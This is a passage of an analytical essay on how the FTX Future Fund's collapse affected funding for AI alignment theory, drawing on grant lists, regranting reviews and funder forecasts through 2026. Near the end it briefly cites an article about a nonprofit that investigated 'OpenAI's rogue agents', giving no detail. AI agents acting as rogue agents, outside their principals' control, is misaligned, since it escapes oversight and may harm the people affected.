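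This may be changing. In 2026, individuals could apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, as well as to Lightcone Commons. The bulletin forecast that BlueDot would give $4 million in quick grants.

### Did the collapse cause a lasting fall in theory funding?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Timing alone therefore cannot show whether any decline in theoretical work after that month reflects the lost funding or what funders and researchers concluded from the new language models.

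The two causes should have affected theory differently, though. If money was the problem, theory should have shrunk along with other work funded by small grants, then recovered when funding returned. If funders or researchers had lost interest, theory's share should have fallen even where money was plentiful.

In the LTFF's lists, theory spending mostly shrank along with everything else. The fund's listed monthly spending fell by 39% between the first and last periods, and its monthly theory spending fell by 43%. If theory had kept its old share of the total, about 90% of its decline would still have happened. Excluding Wentworth, however, theory's share halves from 3.4% to 1.7%, and the smaller budget explains only a little over half of the decline. Wentworth, an established theorist, kept his funding, while less prominent theorists may have lost funding to other subjects. FTX's collapse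 was only one of the reasons the fund had less to spend.

Experiments drew some researchers away from theory. The LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 for work on shard theory in September 2022, and the same amount a year later to look for interpretable features inside language models. Pochinkov's next grant was for studying how separable the parts of a language model are. David Udell went from "conceptual research" in 2022 to technical alignment research with a computing budget in 2023. All three kept their funding, so a lack of money does not explain why they changed direction.

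The SERI MATS training program changed in a similar way. Its aim, according to a June 2022 grant description, was "scaling the number of alignment theorists". In March and April 2024, the LTFF funded seven extensions of projects from the program. Six were mainly experiments on models, and the seventh applied singular learning theory to how trained systems develop values.

This shift began long before FTX. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history of the field's research directions, finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This category is broader than alignment theory, and its share could have fallen even if the number of theorists grew, as long as the rest of the field grew faster. Still, the Future Fund operated for nine months in 2022, so it cannot be the main cause of a decline that spans two decades.

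Theory also lost support because of doubts about its progress. Around 2024, Open Philanthropy considered most agent foundations work below its funding bar, and one SFF adviser guessed that the kinds of work Open Philanthropy had stopped funding could draw on only about a quarter of philanthropic money for AI safety. The bar had risen partly because of FTX, but Open Philanthropy's technical budget was growing by then, and it could have afforded the small sums involved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved away from mathematical work at about the same time. The loss of FTX money is unlikely to be the reason, because the institute had received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor in 2021, according to McAleese.

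There is less evidence about how expecting advanced AI sooner affected funding for theory. In principle it should reduce that funding, because a research program that needs fifteen years is of little use if the systems it is meant for arrive in five. Open Philanthropy's preference in 2023 for evidence of dangerous capabilities may reflect that reasoning, or it may only reflect a desire for results that staff could check. No funder seems to have said how many theory grants it turned down for this reason.

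Theory funding in 2026 is the best evidence against a lasting fall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year recommended $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its own estimate. Four of the recipients work mainly on agent foundations or closely related mathematics:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dovetail | $1,019,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $500,000 |
| James Payor's research on foundations of formal verification | $207,000 |
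| AFFINE, technical research | $203,000 |
| Total | $1,929,000 |

That sum is more than the $1.7 million in grants clearly for theory on the Future Fund's whole public list, and about 93% of it came from Dustin Moskovitz. His main foundation, Coefficient Giving, had mostly passed over agent foundations, but he was now supporting it through a different selection process. This suggests that who makes the decisions matters as well as the amount of money.

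When funding recovered, however, it went to organisations. Altair, who received $8,000 from the LTFF in February 2023, founded Dovetail, whose new grant is more than a hundred times larger. An independent theorist who needed $40,000 in 2023 and gave up cannot benefit from the recovery in the same way.

The collapse was probably a major cause of the shortage of theory grants in 2023, both directly and through the LTFF. It looks like a minor cause of the longer move towards experiments, and total theory funding has not stayed below its level before the Future Fund existed. Theory may still be worse off than if FTX had been honest and solvent. If the Future Fund had kept up its 2022 giving, theorists would have received roughly $3 million to $5 million a year, but its priorities could have changed after ChatGPT, as other funders' did.

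### Losses that leave no record

Grant lists leave out people who never applied. The LTFF received an average of 90 applications a month in early 2023 and 75 a month over the following eleven months, even though the field was attracting more attention. Some people may have heard that the fund was short of money and decided not to apply. Others may have found jobs, or applied to Lightspeed Grants or Manifund instead. If discouraged applicants account for the whole difference, there were about 165 of them, but nobody knows how many wanted to do theory.

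People who joined AI companies also disappear from the grant records. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent interpretability researchers the LTFF had supported. McAleese estimated the median salary at Anthropic at $360,000, while Leake's grant was $60,000 a year. A theorist who took such a job might still have been working on alignment, but probably not on the same problem. The grant records would show only that the theorist had stopped applying, just as they would for someone who had left research altogether.

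## Was it a mistake to fund research this way?

Critics of the Future Fund could argue that its grants were poor choices, or that, even if the grants were good, people should not have built careers and organisations on money from one new fortune. The evidence supports the second criticism better than the first.

### Were the grants any good?

Regrantors were useful for finding people. In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund reported that most regrants had gone to opportunities its staff would not otherwise have known about, and that these seemed about as good as its other grants. Regrants also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Staff thought they would probably have made about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. So the regrantors mostly served as scouts, finding projects that staff themselves thought were worth funding.

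The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million total, while the 110 regrants under $50,000 came to only $2 million. Staff could have disliked all of those small grants and still arrived at 80%. Independent researchers mostly received small grants, so the figure is very little evidence about them. Staff were also grading their own program after less than four months, before most grantees had produced anything.

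More than half the regrantors had made no grants by then. That may reflect badly on how the Fund chose or supported them, but the unspent money was not wasted, and some regrantors may have looked and found nothing good enough. The screening is a more serious concern because staff checked mainly for harm and conflicts of interest, so often only the regrantor had seriously assessed a small project's quality. Because the Fund kept regrantors' names private, outsiders could not check whether they were funding their friends. Readers who defended the secrecy replied that applicants would swamp a named regrantor, who would have to wonder whether every new acquaintance was after money.

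There was a good reason to screen for harm. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, describes the "unilateralist's curse": when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project has to win over only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently. If the project applies to n funders, the chance that at least one pays for it is

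1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each funder has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41% with five funders and almost 100% with a hundred. The Future Fund had more than a hundred regrantors, so it needed someone at the centre who could refuse grants.

By the same formula, having more funders helps good projects that few people understand. If each funder has only a 10% chance of recognising the merit of a piece of mathematics, a project that applies to five has a 41% chance of support. A theory grant is much more likely to be wasted than to do harm, so alignment theory probably gains from having many independent funders.

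Regranting was not the Fund's main route to theorists, though. Lionel Levine's $1.5 million grant, the largest that was clearly for theory, came through the open call. Staff believed their other activities produced more than twice as much value as the call for the time spent. Without the call, they would have missed Levine unless a regrantor happened to know him. He was still working on alignment in 2026, with much less money than the Fund had promised, which suggests the Fund chose well.

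Other funders later decided that the standards of 2022 were too low for the money that remained. The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) higher threshold would have excluded 28% of its own grants from earlier that year. But funders raised their standards because money had disappeared, not because they had found that the old grants had failed. For example, in February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to the team building the forecasting site Manifold Markets, on Linchuan Zhang's recommendation. In the June 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues, Zhang wrote that the team was doing at least as well as he had expected. He had still become less sure of the grant's value, partly because $200,000 was now much harder for the field to spare.

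Accepting weaker projects in 2022 would have made sense if FTX had been about to supply tens of billions of dollars, so the complaint about low standards is largely a complaint about trusting the forecast that it would.

### What the money produced

Nobody seems to have published a systematic evaluation of the alignment research FTX paid for. The Fund planned to review regranting when the trial ended in September 2022, but its staff resigned about six weeks later. They had unusually good material for a review because they had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants. Comparing the two groups' grants could have shown whether giving people their own budgets led to better choices.

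A reader of the June update suggested another method, which any funder that scores applications could still use. The funder would follow up with applicants who scored just above and just below its cut-off for funding. The two groups' projects should have been about equally promising, so if the funded group did much better afterwards, the money was probably the reason.

The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a member of a small statistics team describes using Future Fund money to make a method for designing complex trials about ten million times more efficient. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety, renamed itself Confirm Labs and worked on interpretability. Two members later researched the internal circuits of language models at Anthropic. FTX had backed capable people, but they contributed to AI safety through a different project from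 the one it had funded.

Manifund, which tried regranting with other donors' money, has published its own review, Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. The review describes $143,200 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to the researchers who went on to found Timaeus. The group uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the group's leader, Jesse Hoogland, and knew things about him that a stranger reading an application would not.

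Hoogland said the money let Timaeus start months earlier. He also thought the regrants helped persuade later funders, because anyone could see who had made them and why. The Future Fund's regrantors were anonymous, so they could not have helped a grantee this way. Richardson works for Manifund and was writing partly to attract donors, but he admitted that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway and called his verdicts "low-confidence hot takes".

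Even a thorough evaluation would have trouble judging theory grants. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it told donors to expect little or nothing from most grants and an occasional success big enough to make up for the rest. If one theory grant in fifty succeeds on that scale, a funder who makes three has a 94% chance of seeing no such success, even if the strategy is excellent. FTX's clearest theory grants also numbered three: Levine's group, the mathematician for Vanessa Kosoy's agenda, and the Alignment Research Center.

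It is fairer to ask whether these were reasonable choices at the time. Other funders put their own money into all three projects after the collapse, some after assessing the work themselves. That is moderately good evidence that FTX's theory grants were reasonable. There is no comparable evidence for the small regrants the Fund never listed.

### Should anyone have relied on FTX?

Grantees could not have discovered the fraud at FTX. Even Oliver Habryka, who distrusted Bankman-Fried, did not foresee fraud on that scale. Smaller warning signs were easy to explain away. FTX told Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher with two grants, that she did not need to pay tax on them. She later considered this the clearest sign she had received that something was wrong, but at the time she put it down to the usual messiness of effective altruist organisations.

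Even without suspecting fraud, recipients could have seen that the money might stop, because it came from a few colleagues who had made their fortunes at one young company in a volatile industry. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half in the same year without any dishonesty.

Some organizations were able to vet the donor carefully. The trustees of Our World in Data, for example, turned down $7.5 million after making their own checks. A mathematician offered $40,000 has no trustees and no access to the donor's accounts, and can at most ask when the money will arrive, which legal entity is paying it, and what happens if there is no second grant. It would also be wasteful for hundreds of grantees to investigate the same donor separately. Large charities and the Fund's own staff were in a better position to ask hard questions.

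Van Nostrand had $33,000 in grants to find or train people who could do research like hers. By November 2022 she had spent about 80% of the money, some on her own salary. She stopped the project when she heard that FTX was in trouble. Stopping was easy for her because she was used to gaining and losing clients and kept savings for the gaps between them.

Van Nostrand knew someone who had quit a job and moved to another country on the assumption that FTX's money would continue, and who then had to pay to move home and start again. She thought this would have been a bad decision even if FTX had been honest. She still counted the cost of moving back as money already spent, which the person should not have to return.

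The legal deadline for reclaiming Van Nostrand's own grants passed in November 2024. She decided that the unspent fifth still wasn't hers, since FTX had stolen it and she had done nothing to earn it. She emailed the bankruptcy estate for months without a reply. She then planned to give the money to Feeding America, a food charity, because FTX had shown little interest in American poverty and she did not want stolen money to advance FTX's goals.

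She credited this mostly to the earlier habits that had made the money easy to give up. Theorists would find those habits harder to copy. Working for several clients protects a freelancer, but a difficult proof can take a year of full-time work, and a recent graduate rarely has savings.

Most people who accepted FTX grants had no other donor to turn to, so refusing the money would have meant not doing the research. Someone who received a year's pay in advance and could return to an ordinary job afterwards risked little apart from a clawback, which few could have foreseen.

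The costly mistake was to make lasting commitments that depended on money FTX had not yet paid. Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year doctorate on that basis, and Lightcone expanded. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had a professional staff and billions of dollars of its own. It still lowered its standards because it expected FTX's giving to grow, so it is hard to blame a student for sharing that expectation.

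### What protection would have cost

Paying for several years at the start protects researchers if their funder disappears. Take a funder with $1.5 million a year and researchers who cost $50,000 each:

| | One-year grants | Three-year grants, paid at the start |
|---|---|---|
| New grants each year | 30 | 10 |
| Researchers supported in year 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Researchers supported in year 2 | 30 | 20 |
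| Researchers supported from year 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Position if the funder fails just after making its year 3 grants | All 30 have one year left | Ten have one year left, ten have two and ten have three |

Both approaches eventually support the same number of people, but the longer grants support fewer at first, which loses 30 person-years of work in the first two years. The funder also cannot stop paying for a project that goes badly in its first six months. The researchers must receive all the money up front, because a promise of later instalments is worth nothing if the donor goes bankrupt. Even money they have already received can be clawed back, so this measure protects them much better from an honest donor's bad luck than from fraud.

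Funders could also hold reserves. The Long-Term Future Fund explained in 2023 that it evened out its spending over months but generally not over years. In a good year it would look for more applicants and lower its threshold for funding, and in a bad year it would raise the threshold or refer applicants elsewhere. Its managers did not consider themselves experts on when to spend, and they could not invest idle money as boldly as an individual donor or a large foundation could. Donors had also complained when funds were slow to spend.

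These are reasonable arguments, but they leave applicants to bear sudden losses of funding. A reserve large enough to help would have been expensive, though. Six months of spending at $1 million a month is $6 million, about half of what the fund paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund would have had to refuse about half its grants to save that much from the same income.

A project with two funders can survive the loss of one. Many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has occasionally offered to match other donors' money to encourage this. Under Lightcone Commons' process, donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

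But each extra funder means another application and another person who has to understand the work, and it is hard to find even one such person for an obscure piece of mathematics. Caps and matching can also make a funding shock worse. If a large donor will pay only half of a project's costs, the project loses $2 for every $1 that its other donors withdraw. Under the LTFF's two-for-one matching in 2023, the loss was $3 for every $1.

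Cutting stipends by 20% would let a fund support 25% more people, or pay the same people for 15 months instead of 12. After the collapse, Habryka considered a substantial cut to help the field cope better with funding shocks, but he was unsure. He had been trying to pay enough to keep talented people from going into industry, without attracting applicants who mainly wanted a salary and little supervision. He also thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees because they cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

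He used these principles to suggest $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's alignment research, more than twice what Kosoy was receiving from her two funders. Funders could clearly have paid some people less, though Turner might then have taken a job elsewhere. Lower pay also makes it harder for researchers to save, which shifts some of the financial risk from the fund to its grantees.

None of these measures would have fully protected independent theorists in 2022. Paying for two years upfront seems the best value, because theorists cost little to fund and their work is hard to assess after only one year.

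### How exposed is alignment theory in 2026?

The forecasts for 2026 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for 56%, down from nearly three-quarters in 2025. It and Longview Philanthropy, the second largest funder, together account for about 76%. Longview advises a range of donors, so they are unlikely to all stop giving at once. But Coefficient Giving still depends mainly on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expected about $1 billion for AI in 2026 from the couple's foundation alone.

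Funding for alignment theory appears to be more concentrated than funding for the field as a whole. Moskovitz is the source of about 93% of the $1.93 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round recommended for four theory groups. Coefficient Giving has also approved an initial $10 million for Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that staff approved the funding 12 days after first speaking with him.

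If all of that $10 million came from Moskovitz and Tuna and went to theory, they would supply about 99% of the $11.9 million. The true share is lower, because these figures leave out British public funding and ARC's other donors, and the institute may not work only on theory. But no other private donor is known to give theory nearly as much.

This money's dependence on AI companies is harder to measure. Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models. The couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). That was 2.5% of the $20 billion fortune in the article's headline, so their giving could survive a collapse at Anthropic alone. A general fall in technology shares would hurt much more, as it did in 2022.

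Newer donors are much more exposed to changes in a single company's valuation. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that pledge at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. By June the valuation had risen to $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). If the founders still held the same shares, their pledge was then worth about $96 billion, and it could lose value just as quickly.

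Unlike FTX, Anthropic earns real revenue from a product, and donations of legitimately earned shares would not face the same clawbacks. But the pledges are not legally binding, and the shares could lose most of their value before anyone donates them.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies will shrink just when scrutiny matters more. But if share prices rise because AI is improving quickly, safety research receives more money when it is most urgent, and if they fall because progress has stalled, researchers have more time. The danger is that shares fall for financial reasons while the models keep improving. Theory would then suffer badly, because an unfinished proof may be worth very little.

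Donors' ties to AI companies matter less for the content of theory than for evaluations of AI models. METR, which evaluates models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to protect its impartiality. A mathematician proving theorems about learning has less reason to refuse them, since other mathematicians can check the proofs regardless of who funded the work.

Small donors are losing two of their usual ways to offset this concentration. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it has relied on the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund to choose projects since 2023, and that both are closing.

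Lewars usefully suggests judging over-reliance by whether another funder could take over if the main one left. By that standard, agent foundations is vulnerable but cheap to rescue. The four groups' $1.93 million is about 0.1% of what the field's funders expected to give in 2026, so several other funders could afford it if they had someone who could judge the work and their own assets had not fallen at the same time. Kosoy's team is safer because much of its money comes from the British government, whose budget does not depend directly on share prices.
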